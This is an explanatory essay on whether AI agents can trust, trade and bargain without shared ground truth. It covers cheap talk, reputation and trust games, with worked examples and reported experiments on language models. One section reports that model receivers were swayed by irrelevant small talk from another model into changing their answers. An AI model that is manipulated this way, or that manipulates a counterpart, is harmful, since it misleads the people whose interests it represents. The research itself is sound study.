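# Do AI agents need shared ground truth to trust, trade and bargain?

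## What does shared ground truth mean, and which parts of it can be missing?

Ground truth is the actual state or outcome that a claim, a report or a price is about. For example, a repaired pump either holds water or leaks, and a central bank either raises its interest rate next month or doesn't, whether or not anyone checks. Economists and game theorists study how agents (people, firms, computer programs) choose when each one's result depends on what the others do. In their standard models, the agents share a good deal of truth. They eventually see the outcome, or they start from the same beliefs, or they at least interpret a contract's words the same way.

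AI agents, which are programs that act with authority delegated by a person or firm, cannot always count on shared ground truth. Two agents may come from different developers, meet once, and trade in work that neither owner will ever inspect. Whether they can still trust each other, arrive at sensible prices and strike bargains depends on what is missing. "Shared ground truth" can mean at least five things, and an agent may have one of them but lack another.

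### Five kinds of reference

The most literal meaning of shared ground truth is an outcome that somebody eventually checks. Verification is any event that reveals the ground truth to someone who can act on it. A buyer who finds the pump leaking after the plumber has left the country has learned the truth, but can't get a refund, sue or take business away from the plumber, so no verification has taken place. Verification also doesn't require prior agreement. Two people who bet on an election will both accept the count, even if they started from very different odds.

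Those two people lack a common prior, a single probability distribution that all agents start from before any of them receives private information. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, observes that virtually all of game theory and information economics assumes one. Under that assumption, people who disagree must have seen different evidence. In his example without a common prior, an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner puts the chance of the low value at 2/3 and so expects 4/3, while another agent puts it at 1/3 and expects 5/3. Both are risk-neutral, neither has private information, and each knows the other's odds. At a price of 3/2 both expect to gain 1/6, so both want to trade, although one of them is certain to lose. Agents can also share a prior but never learn the facts of a particular case. Two insurers may agree exactly on how often garages skimp on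 brake repairs, yet never find out whether a garage skimped on a given car.

Morris (1995) questioned the common prior in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*. He asked why economists let agents differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each decision maker.

The assumption is also hard to test. Lipman proves that a common prior has almost no implications for agents' beliefs short of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class privately knows that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she alone knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Lipman's result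 covers models with finitely many states whose agents have different priors but agree on which states are possible. For any such model, another model with a common prior gives the agents the same beliefs, the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on through a thousand levels or any other finite number. So no finite round of questions about what agents currently believe could show that they have different priors rather than different information.

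Agents can disagree about the odds of an event only if they have the same event in mind. This requires a shared description, meaning categories of states and actions similar enough for each agent to interpret the other's claims. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier calls this shared understanding. In an example from his *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), two traders both know which event "a hike" refers to but give it different probabilities, so they share a description but not beliefs. Suppose instead that a seller agent calls fruit "fresh" if it stayed below four degrees in transit, while a buyer agent calls it "fresh" if it was picked within the last three days. Both will be there when the crate opens, so they have verification, but without a shared description they have no common answer to whether the seller kept its promise.

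Another kind of reference concerns the other agent's reasoning. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects to find them, and so on. The couple know the building, want the same thing, and will soon find out whether they have succeeded. But they lack a base case, a step in this chain of reasoning that doesn't depend on another. If both love cappuccino, and this is common knowledge between them, the coffee bar can serve as the base case.

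The last part is the disagreement point, which is the payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement. A web designer and a client may agree on what a finished site would be worth and what it would cost to build. But if the client thinks walking away costs nothing, and the designer thinks a client who walks away owes money for the draft, a price that seems like an even split to the client will seem like a concession to the designer. Learning more about the site won't resolve that disagreement.

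### A job that nobody checks

Trust means relying on another agent that could gain by letting you down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports that most philosophers define trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what it is. For Annette Baier, the difference is that trust can be betrayed, while someone who merely relies on something, such as an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. Economists mostly set motives aside and ask whether the other party has an incentive to behave. Both groups agree that trusting makes you vulnerable, so you don't need trust if you have a guarantee.

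For example, a buyer agent can order a job from a seller agent at a price of 7, which it pays regardless of the result. The job is worth 10 to the buyer if the seller does it carefully and 0 if not. Careful work costs the seller 4 and careless work costs it 1.

| What happens | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, careful work | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 6 |
| Order, careless work | 0 − 7 = −7 | 7 − 1 = 6 | −1 |
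| No order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the two deal once and nobody verifies the work. Once it has the order, the seller gets 6 from careless work and 3 from careful work, so it is careless. Negotiating a different price does not help, because at any fixed price the seller still gets 3 more from careless work. The buyer can foresee this, so it places no order and gets 0 instead of −7. Both sides get 0, although each would have gotten 3 if the buyer had ordered and the seller had been careful. Their strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by deviating alone. The buyer would lose 7 by ordering, and the seller would gain nothing by resolving to be careful, since it would still have no order.

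This way of reasoning, from the last move back to the first, is called backward induction, and it is much older than game theory. David Hume used it in 1740 on two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help to bring in a full harvest. The farmer with the later crop sees that once she has helped her neighbour, he will have nothing more to gain from her, so she stays at home and both lose part of their corn. Hume's farmers can see who helped, but seeing this is not enough for verification because they cannot do anything about it afterwards.

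Economists have several names for games with this shape. James (2001), in *The Trust Paradox*, uses the Trust-Honor Game, in which one player chooses whether to trust and the other chooses whether to honour that trust or exploit it. In the only equilibrium, the first player distrusts and the second would exploit trust if it were given. Arce, in *Taking corporate culture seriously*, credits the best-known version, the trust game, to David Kreps.

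The buyer and the seller fail to make a deal even though verification is the only item on the list they lack. They describe the job in the same way and agree on what it costs and what it is worth. Their reasoning has a base case in the seller's final choice, and both know that no deal means a payoff of 0. Refusing to deal doesn't require full common knowledge, and it takes much less shared knowledge than meeting does. The buyer only needs to know the seller's payoffs, and to know that the seller knows them too and will take the larger. Schelling's couple, by contrast, need in principle an endless chain of expectations before either has a decisive reason to head for a particular floor.

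The argument assumes that the buyer is sure of the seller's motives. Suppose instead that the buyer thinks the seller will work carefully with probability *p*. An order then earns the buyer 10*p* − 7 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.7. In this deal, trusting the seller means thinking it more than 70 per cent likely to do the job properly.

People often do extend trust of this kind. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, ran an experiment that ruled out reputation, contracts and punishment. Both members of a pair received $10. The first could send any part of it to an anonymous partner, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. Backward induction implies that if both players are selfish, the first should send nothing. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook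 page on the experiment, 30 of the 32 first movers sent something. The average was $5.16, and five people sent all $10. The induction is still valid for selfish players who know each other to be selfish, but the result shows that many people don't assume an anonymous stranger is selfish. Whether an AI agent should assume this depends on how that agent and its counterpart behave, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

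James sorts the economists' remedies into four groups: change the players' preferences, write an explicit contract, rely on an implicit one, or repeat the game. The explicit contract shows the value of verification most clearly. The buyer pays to have the work checked, and a third party fines a careless seller. With the numbers above, James's conditions make careful trade an equilibrium if the check costs less than 3, the buyer's whole gain from a careful job, and the fine exceeds 3, the extra the seller makes by being careless (6 instead of 3). Withholding part of the payment also works. If the buyer holds back 4 of the 7 until the check is complete, a careless seller ends with 2 and a careful one with 3.

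If the two agents expect to deal again, the seller has to weigh the 3 it can pocket today against the profits it would lose later. The outcome depends on the discount factor, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. At a factor of 0.9, a profit of 3 next period is worth 2.7 now. The factor has no effect in a single deal because there are no later payoffs.

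James objects to all such remedies because once the seller has an incentive to be careful, the buyer is no longer exposed, and it seems odd to say that the buyer trusts. He is right when a check is sure to happen and a fine is sure to follow if the seller fails it. Repeated trade, however, reduces the buyer's exposure without removing it, so the buyer still needs some trust. A seller that behaves for the sake of future orders could still take the extra 3 today, and the buyer may have misjudged how much the seller values those orders.

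### What counts as working

In the example, trust works when the buyer orders, the seller is careful, and neither would gain by changing only its own plan. One honest job from a seller that had every reason to cheat doesn't count, because the buyer was just lucky. Trust can also partly work. If sellers are careful in 80 per cent of jobs, the buyer makes an average of 1 per order instead of 3, which is still better than not ordering. If they are careful in only 60 per cent, the buyer loses an average of 1 per order and should stop ordering.

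A market works only if trades that create value happen and the price follows the ground truth. Price discovery is the process by which trading brings dispersed information into a price. Suppose that some sellers are careful and others careless, and that a few buyers can tell which are which. If price discovery works, these buyers' orders push up the price of careful work, and a newcomer can learn something about each seller from what they charge. If every job still sells for 7, the newcomer learns nothing from the price, however many jobs are sold.

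A bargain works when the parties reach an agreement that leaves each at least as well off as it would be without one (its disagreement point), and no other available agreement would make one better off without hurting the other. If the seller's careful work is assured, every price from 4 to 10 meets both conditions, because each splits the same total of 6. The buyer might consider a price of 9.50 unfair because it would gain only 0.50, but the bargain would still have worked. Bargaining fails when two agents could both gain from some price in that range but don't agree on one.

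## Can talk carry information when no claim can be checked?

A buyer that cannot check a job might ask the seller how it went. Suppose the buyer holds back 4 of the price of 7, as in the earlier example, and releases the money if the seller's answer convinces it that the work was careful. A careful seller ends with 3 if the buyer believes it and −1 if not, while a careless seller ends with 6 or 2. Being believed is worth 4 to either kind of seller, so both send the message "I worked carefully". A buyer that thought 60 per cent of sellers were careful before reading the message should still think so afterwards.

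Economists call such a message cheap talk, meaning that it is free to send, binds nobody, and can't be checked by the receiver. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that wants to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If high ability would make the easy job boring and low ability would make the hard job overwhelming, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can just ask her. But if she wants the hard job regardless because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm will learn nothing. The seller's message is uninformative for the same reason, because the seller wants the money whatever it did.

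### What a biased sender can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the two sides' interests partly overlap. For example, a contractor agent inspects a broken machine and learns that the repair needs *t* days, where *t* is between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely. The buyer agent can't see the machine, so it reads the contractor's message and authorises *y* days of paid work. The buyer wants *y* to equal *t*, and loses (*y* − *t*)². The contractor wants *b* extra days, and loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Both agents know *b*, the contractor's bias.

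Exact reports can't work here. If the buyer took the contractor's figure at face value, the contractor would add *b* to it. If the buyer then subtracted *b*, the contractor would add 2*b*, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument only rules out precise messages. If the contractor has to choose between "short job" and "long job", calling a short job long may get the contractor far more time than it wants, so it does better by being honest.

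Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the contractor in effect reports only which of several intervals contains *t*. The interval boundaries, *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, run from 0 to 1. When the buyer learns which interval contains *t*, it authorises the midpoint of that interval, which minimises its expected loss.

Now consider a contractor whose repair needs exactly *a*ᵢ days, which puts it on the line between two intervals. It must be indifferent between the two messages. If it strictly preferred the upper one, contractors with slightly shorter jobs would prefer it too, and they would misreport. Indifference means that the contractor's ideal, *a*ᵢ + *b*, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

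*a*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [ (*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 + (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives the boundary rule:

*a*ᵢ₊₁ = 2*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. The contractor can be more precise about short jobs because saying a job is short goes against its bias.

With *b* = 0.1 and two intervals, the rule gives *a*₂ = 2*a*₁ + 0.4. Since *a*₂ must be 1, the split is at 0.3. The buyer authorises 0.15 days for a "short" job and 0.65 for a "long" one. A contractor with a 0.3-day job would like 0.4 days, which is 0.25 away from both. A contractor with a 0.2-day job would like 0.3 days, so it prefers 0.15 to 0.65 and truthfully reports a short job. Three intervals are impossible because their lengths would be *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which total more than 1.

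Even this one-word message cuts the buyer's average loss to about 0.031. If the buyer heard nothing and always authorised half a day, its average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The contractor's average loss is 0.01 higher than the buyer's in both cases, so it gains just as much from talking. The lack of verification hurts the contractor as well as the buyer, because the contractor's average loss would be only 0.01 if it could bind itself to report *t* exactly.

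The "short" interval has length (1 − 4*b*)/2, so it shrinks as the bias grows and reaches zero at *b* = 0.25. From that point only the uninformative equilibrium remains, in which the contractor's messages do not depend on *t* and the buyer authorises half a day whatever it reads. This equilibrium also exists at every smaller bias. If the buyer ignores all messages, the contractor may as well send random ones, which the buyer is right to ignore. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that Crawford and Sobel argued only informally for expecting the most informative equilibrium, and that later work gave this some formal support.

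A seller that just wants to make a sale can't make credible claims about a single product, but it may be able to say credibly which of two is better. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, each worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer. The buyer will take at most one, and only if it is worth more than an outside option whose value is also between 0 and 1. If the seller names the better good, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie because it earns the same from either good. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, since a seller with a slight preference for selling one of the goods could name that one whether or not it is better.

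Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found evidence of informative cheap talk in a real market. In millions of online bargaining exchanges, items with asking prices at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower, but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will cut the price for a quick sale. A patient seller gains little by copying them, because a round asking price would attract lower offers for that seller too.

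### How signals get their meaning

The contractor and the buyer already share the words "short" and "long", but the philosopher David Lewis showed in the 1960s that meaning doesn't require a prior language. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees which of two states holds and turns on a red or blue light. The receiver sees only the light and picks one of two actions. Both get 1 if the action fits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

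At first neither light means anything. But if the sender happens to show red in the first state and the receiver happens to pick the right action, both get a reward. Agents that tend to repeat whatever earned a reward are then more likely to make the same choices again, and over many rounds this chance pairing of light and state can become a code.

Red could just as well have come to stand for the second state, because the payoffs favour neither code. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about Sally, who could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the firm understood her. Two pairs of agents that learn separately may end up with opposite codes. If a sender from one pair then meets a receiver from the other, they will get every case wrong, which is worse than guessing, even though they want the same thing.

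Learning a code this way also takes feedback, because a receiver that never finds out whether its action fitted the state can't learn what "red" means. Agents in a Lewis game can do without a shared language because they can check the result. With neither a shared language nor a way to check, they couldn't communicate even with a common interest.

Farrell and Rabin think people seldom have this problem. People share a rich language, start from the usual meaning of the words, and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. On this view, the uninformative equilibrium is absurd when Sally has no such reason, because the firm would have to deliberately misunderstand plain English.

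### Which promises deserve belief

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. If two friends want to eat together and don't mind where, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests, so the listener can rely on it. The seller's promise "I will work carefully" fails both, because the seller wants the buyer to believe the promise whether or not it is true, and would still earn more from careless work after getting the order.

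The economist Robert Aumann raised a harder case, where a promise passes one test but fails the other. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she will want to keep her word, because 9 beats 8. But she would also want Calliope to believe her if she were planning to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the promise.

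With these payoffs, Calliope should hunt stag only if she thinks Artemis is more than 87.5 per cent likely to do so. Farrell and Rabin think Aumann's argument has merit, but suspect that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to hunt stag. That is a guess about how people behave, and the payoffs alone can't show whether it is right.

*Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2006) shows that several standard tests for credible messages no longer apply if the receiver might listen to another message afterwards. However, *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed than the other.

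### Asking a second agent

The buyer could also ask someone else about the repair. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts one after the other. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, and a debate with rebuttals may bring out the whole truth. So a buyer that has already heard from one contractor should skip a second contractor and ask an insurer that pays for repair time.

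Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a question has several dimensions, two senders can generally reveal everything, however large their conflict of interest with the receiver. As Wolitzky explains, the receiver asks each sender only about matters on which that sender has no bias. Suppose the buyer needs to know both the repair time and the cost of parts. The contractor wants to exaggerate the time but doesn't care about the parts, while the parts supplier wants to exaggerate the cost of parts but doesn't care about the time. The buyer can ask the contractor about the parts and the supplier about the time.

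Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) found that this scheme can fail when only some combinations of answers are possible. If the total for time and parts has a known limit, the contractor may understate the cost of parts in order to claim more hours.

### What the listener must already know

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the buyer never learns how long the repair really needed. Talk can therefore carry information without verification, but only because the agents share other things, including a common prior. Both think every length of job is equally likely, so the contractor can predict that the buyer will authorise 0.65 days if it says "long". If the buyer privately believed that most long jobs take nearly a full day, it would authorise more, and a contractor that knew this would change the length at which it starts saying "long".

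Both agents must also know the bias. Suppose the buyer thinks the contractor wants 0.1 extra days, but it wants 0.3. The buyer still authorises 0.15 or 0.65 days, but the contractor now reports a "long" job whenever *t* is above 0.1. Those jobs need 0.55 days on average, and the buyer pays for 0.65. The buyer can't discover the mistake because it never sees *t*.

Finally, the contractor's payoff depends on the truth. It wants more time for a long job than for a short one, so it has a reason to distinguish them. A seller that wants its last 4 regardless of what it did has no such reason, even if the buyer knows its motives perfectly.

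### Language models as senders and receivers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models the contractor's role. Each model saw the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent one short message. The receiver, a statistical program, estimated the state from the message. Over 39,569 calls, Hasani Balyani and colleagues compared the information in the messages with the most that an equilibrium allows. Their scale runs from 0, where the messages reveal nothing about the state, to 1, where they reveal it fully.

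| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often. The other models mostly stated the true figure plus their bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. People in similar experiments also tend to reveal more information than the equilibrium predicts.

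Some of the models could produce the equilibrium messages when the prompt gave the number of intervals to use. In tests by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The formula for the intervals is standard, so the successful models may have reproduced it from training data rather than derived it.

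This openness is less reassuring for a buyer that can't check anything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted the receiving program to past messages paired with the true states, so it could correct for exaggeration and the senders gained nothing by exaggerating. With such a receiver, being vague would have left them worse off. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

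Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, play ten-round games in 19,200 pairs. In half of the pairs, each player sent a one-sentence message about its intentions before every round. With messages, players changed their action between rounds 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent without. They also chose the cooperative action 18 to 23 percentage points more often, depending on the game.

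The messages probably did not work by conveying intentions. They also steadied play in Harmony, a game in which the cooperative action is better whatever the other player does, so players don't need to know each other's plans. Without messages, two of the models, Qwen and Granite, mostly alternated between the two actions in all four games, and these models account for most of the overall effect. Messages steadied play in 21 of 24 comparisons in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a promise to cooperate in a single round fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, but in only 14 of 24 in the Stag Hunt. Repeated play can give agents other reasons to cooperate, which the next section discusses.

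Receivers can also respond to talk that has no bearing on the question. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 with copies of themselves in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In some runs the two copies made small talk for three turns. In others they started from a friendly script, or the receiver's instructions described an existing relationship. The sender then argued against the receiver's default answer to one of 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, using the same argument in every condition.

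Averaged over the three models, small talk made the receiver 15.5 to 18.1 percentage points more likely to change its answer, depending on the style of conversation. A sender with no instructions on how to build rapport did about as well as one told to use humour or empathy. In 1,225 comparisons between politicians, small talk made a change of answer 5.4 to 9.9 points more likely. A dishonest sender can make small talk as easily as an honest one, so a receiver reasoning like Farrell and Rabin's firm would have ignored it. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

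Buyl and colleagues also gave the receivers an 18-question trust scale from psychology and 36 investment games, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Small talk raised the models' stated trust in their partner by 6.5 to 14.8 points, but its effect on investment at the $100,000 budget ranged from −10 to +6.2 points. Across all the ways of building trust, larger increases in stated trust tended to go with smaller increases in investment at the $1,000 budget (rank correlation −0.54). Stated trust was also almost unrelated to persuasion, with correlations of 0.13 for the contentious questions and −0.14 for the politicians, so it was a poor guide to how easily a partner could mislead the model.

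## Does reputation work when cheating is rarely or never discovered?

A seller who trades repeatedly with a buyer could lose future orders by doing careless work, but a buyer that never finds out has no reason to stop ordering. We can use the earlier buyer-and-seller example to estimate how often the buyer has to find out to deter careless work.

### How often the buyer must find out

As before, the buyer pays 7 per job, careful work leaves the seller with 3, and careless work leaves it with 6. The buyer now orders one job per period. After each job, the buyer learns with probability *q* whether the work was careful. Once it learns that a job was careless, it never orders again. The seller's discount factor is *d*.

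A seller that is always careful earns 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) today. One careless job brings it 3 extra now, but with probability *q* it loses all its later profits, which are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × 3*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3, or *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*

At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.11, so the buyer only has to discover about one careless job in nine. The threshold is the same for a seller that plans to cheat on every job. But if the buyer never discovers cheating (*q* = 0), the seller's expected loss from it is zero, so honesty is never more profitable, however patient the seller is.

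This is a calculation from the example's numbers, not a published result. It makes the generous assumptions that the buyer never mistakes careful work for careless work, carelessness in old jobs is never discovered later, the seller can't replace a lost buyer, and neither side knows which job will be last. If both knew, backward induction from the last job would rule out every order.

The threshold also depends on the price, which determines how much the seller stands to lose. At a price of *P*, the seller's honest profit is *P* − 4, and the threshold is 3/(*P* − 4) times (1 − *d*)/*d*.

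| Discount factor | *q* needed at a price of 5 | At a price of 7 | At a price of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

A buyer that can rarely check the work should therefore be wary of pushing the price down. At a price of 5, it would keep 5 per job instead of 3, but it would have to discover three times as many careless jobs to keep the seller honest.

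False alarms also raise the threshold. If the buyer wrongly condemns a careful job with probability *f*, and leaves for good when it does, the threshold at a price of 7 is (1 − *d*)/*d* + 2*f*. False alarms add one *f* by narrowing the difference between how honest and dishonest sellers fare, and another by shortening the future an honest seller can expect. With *f* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.9, the buyer must catch 21 per cent of careless jobs, and it will drop an honest seller after 20 jobs on average.

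### What the folk theorem requires players to see

The general version of this argument is the folk theorem, which covers games that the same players repeat without a known end. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

In the example, that floor is 0 for both sides. Careful work therefore qualifies at a price of 5 or 9. So does an arrangement in which the buyer tolerates one careless job in every ten, which would give the buyer an average of 2 and the seller 3.3. Never trading is also an equilibrium. The theorem shows that trust is possible between patient agents, but it gives no reason to expect trust and no way to choose among the arrangements.

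The standard version assumes that every player sees what every other player did. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin relaxed this in 1994 by letting the players see only a public signal, such as a test result that both sides can read. The signal may be noisy, but its probabilities have to depend on what the players did, in a way that distinguishes one player's cheating from another's. At *q* = 0 the buyer sees the same thing whatever the seller does, so patience doesn't help.

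Reputation can fail for a different reason when signals are private. Suppose the buyer tests each job, the seller never sees the results, and even careful work occasionally fails. If the buyer expects the seller to be careful every time, it should attribute a failed test to bad luck. Ending the relationship would cost the buyer 3 per job, and the seller doesn't know the test failed, so the buyer would rather keep ordering. A seller that foresees this has no reason to be careful.

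A public test avoids this because both sides expect trade to stop after a failure. If the buyer did place another order, the seller would be careless with it, so the buyer is right not to order.

Two 1998 papers, one by Olivier Compte and the other by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, showed that players can often solve the problem by talking. They periodically announce what they have seen, which gives them a common record to act on. These announcements are cheap talk, so the players need a reason not to lie. A buyer that got a discount for each complaint would complain about every job. But if three firms trade with one another, a complaint by A about B could lead to a discount for C, so that A gains nothing by lying. Both papers proved versions of the folk theorem under conditions on the signals. However, talk can only pool what the players have observed, so even honest announcements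 are useless if nobody's signal depends on the seller's care.

### Reputation as a belief about type

So far the seller's reputation has only been a threat, since everyone knew the seller would cheat if cheating paid. In everyday use, reputation also means what people believe about someone's character. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, modelled this in 1982. In their models, a chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the market, so backward induction implies that it will never fight. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the store likes fighting, even a store that doesn't will fight the early ones to maintain that belief. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, in *On Reputation with Imperfect Monitoring*, describe the general lesson as a small amount of uncertainty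 having a large effect on equilibrium payoffs.

By the same reasoning, reputation can still work in the buyer-and-seller example even when everyone knows which job is the last. Suppose a seller works for a series of different buyers, each of whom sees how all the earlier jobs turned out. A few sellers are careful by nature, and the rest are opportunists. For simplicity, suppose also that the seller doesn't discount the future.

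On the last job, a buyer orders only if it thinks the seller is at least 70 per cent likely to be the careful type. With two jobs left, 49 per cent is enough, because an opportunist will sometimes do careful work to try to win one more order that it can exploit. At that belief, it does so just often enough to make careful work 70 per cent likely overall, and a buyer that sees careful work raises its belief to 70 per cent. Each additional job multiplies the required belief by 0.7, so with ten jobs left, about 3 per cent is enough. If buyers start at 10 per cent and there are 20 jobs, even an opportunist always does careful work on the first 13.

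*A Theory of Credibility* (Joel Sobel, 1985) models an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. The listener learns after each decision whether the advice was true. An enemy can gain by telling the truth while little is at stake, then lying when a large decision comes up. A record of honest advice on small decisions is therefore weak evidence that the adviser will be honest about a much larger one.

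These results describe particular equilibria, but in 1989 Fudenberg and Levine proved a bound that holds in every equilibrium. If buyers give some positive probability, however small, to the seller being always careful, a very patient seller can earn almost as much as if it could bind itself to careful work. This is because a buyer refuses only when it thinks careful work is less than 70 per cent likely. If it then sees careful work, Bayes' rule multiplies its belief that the seller is always careful by more than 1/0.7. Starting from a belief of 1 per cent, this can happen at most 12 times before buyers are convinced.

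The argument has a gap when applied to the example, because a buyer that doesn't order sees no work and so has no reason to change its mind. It needs a way to watch the seller without hiring it. More generally, all these models rely on the results of past work becoming known. If *q* is 0, a seller's hundredth customer knows no more than its first did, and still needs to start out 70 per cent confident.

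### How reputations fade, and how they can do harm

Noisy monitoring limits how long a reputation can last. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that a player can't indefinitely keep a reputation for behaviour that wouldn't be an equilibrium if the player's type were known. Once buyers are nearly sure that a seller is careful by nature, they blame a bad result on luck, so an opportunist can get away with an occasional careless job. But the bad results from those jobs slowly accumulate in the record, and buyers eventually learn that the seller is an opportunist. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same economists, extended the result to reputations that only the other party can see.

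This result is about the very long run, and an opportunist may profit from its reputation for years before buyers learn what it is. Trade can continue even after that, because buyers can still rely on a seller that has enough future business to lose. The threshold for *q* then applies again.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. A mechanic can see whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine, but motorists only see which repair the car got. Most mechanics want to do the right repair, while a few bad ones always replace the engine. Suppose motorists think 10 per cent of mechanics are bad, and half of all cars really need a new engine. After one engine replacement, they will think the mechanic 18 per cent likely to be bad. After three in a row, they will think it 47 per cent likely. At some point, an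 honest mechanic will do a tune-up on a car that needs an engine to protect their reputation. Motorists can foresee this, so they stay away.

According to Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, such markets collapse because customers care only about the present deal and can refuse it, and because anything the seller might do to attract them could also make the seller look bad. The earlier example avoids this problem if checks are accurate, because careful work then never makes a seller look careless. Ely and Välimäki also show that the mechanic's market can avoid the losses if motorists, too, have long-run objectives. An agent that manages a fleet of cars might keep using an honest mechanic to learn more about the mechanic, whereas a motorist passing through has no reason to.

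Erasing old records is not an easy fix. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if motorists see a long recent history, one bad signal leads some to stay away, and their absence deters later ones. If they see only a short history, the mechanic has no reason to pander, but motorists never learn enough for the record to affect their choices.

### The price of a new name

A seller with a bad record can also try to start again under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this in a model where every player can see the complete history of every name, but players can change names for free. In each period the players are paired at random. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one does, the cooperator loses 1 and the other gets 2. If neither does, both get 0.

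Players who can't change their names can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous period. But if new names are free, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Everyone could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single offence, but in a large population somebody will soon cheat by mistake, and cooperation will collapse.

Under Friedman and Resnick's remedy, established players often cheat newcomers, who put up with it to become established themselves. A player who changes names has to start again as a newcomer. Honest newcomers are treated the same way, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large and mistakes are rare.

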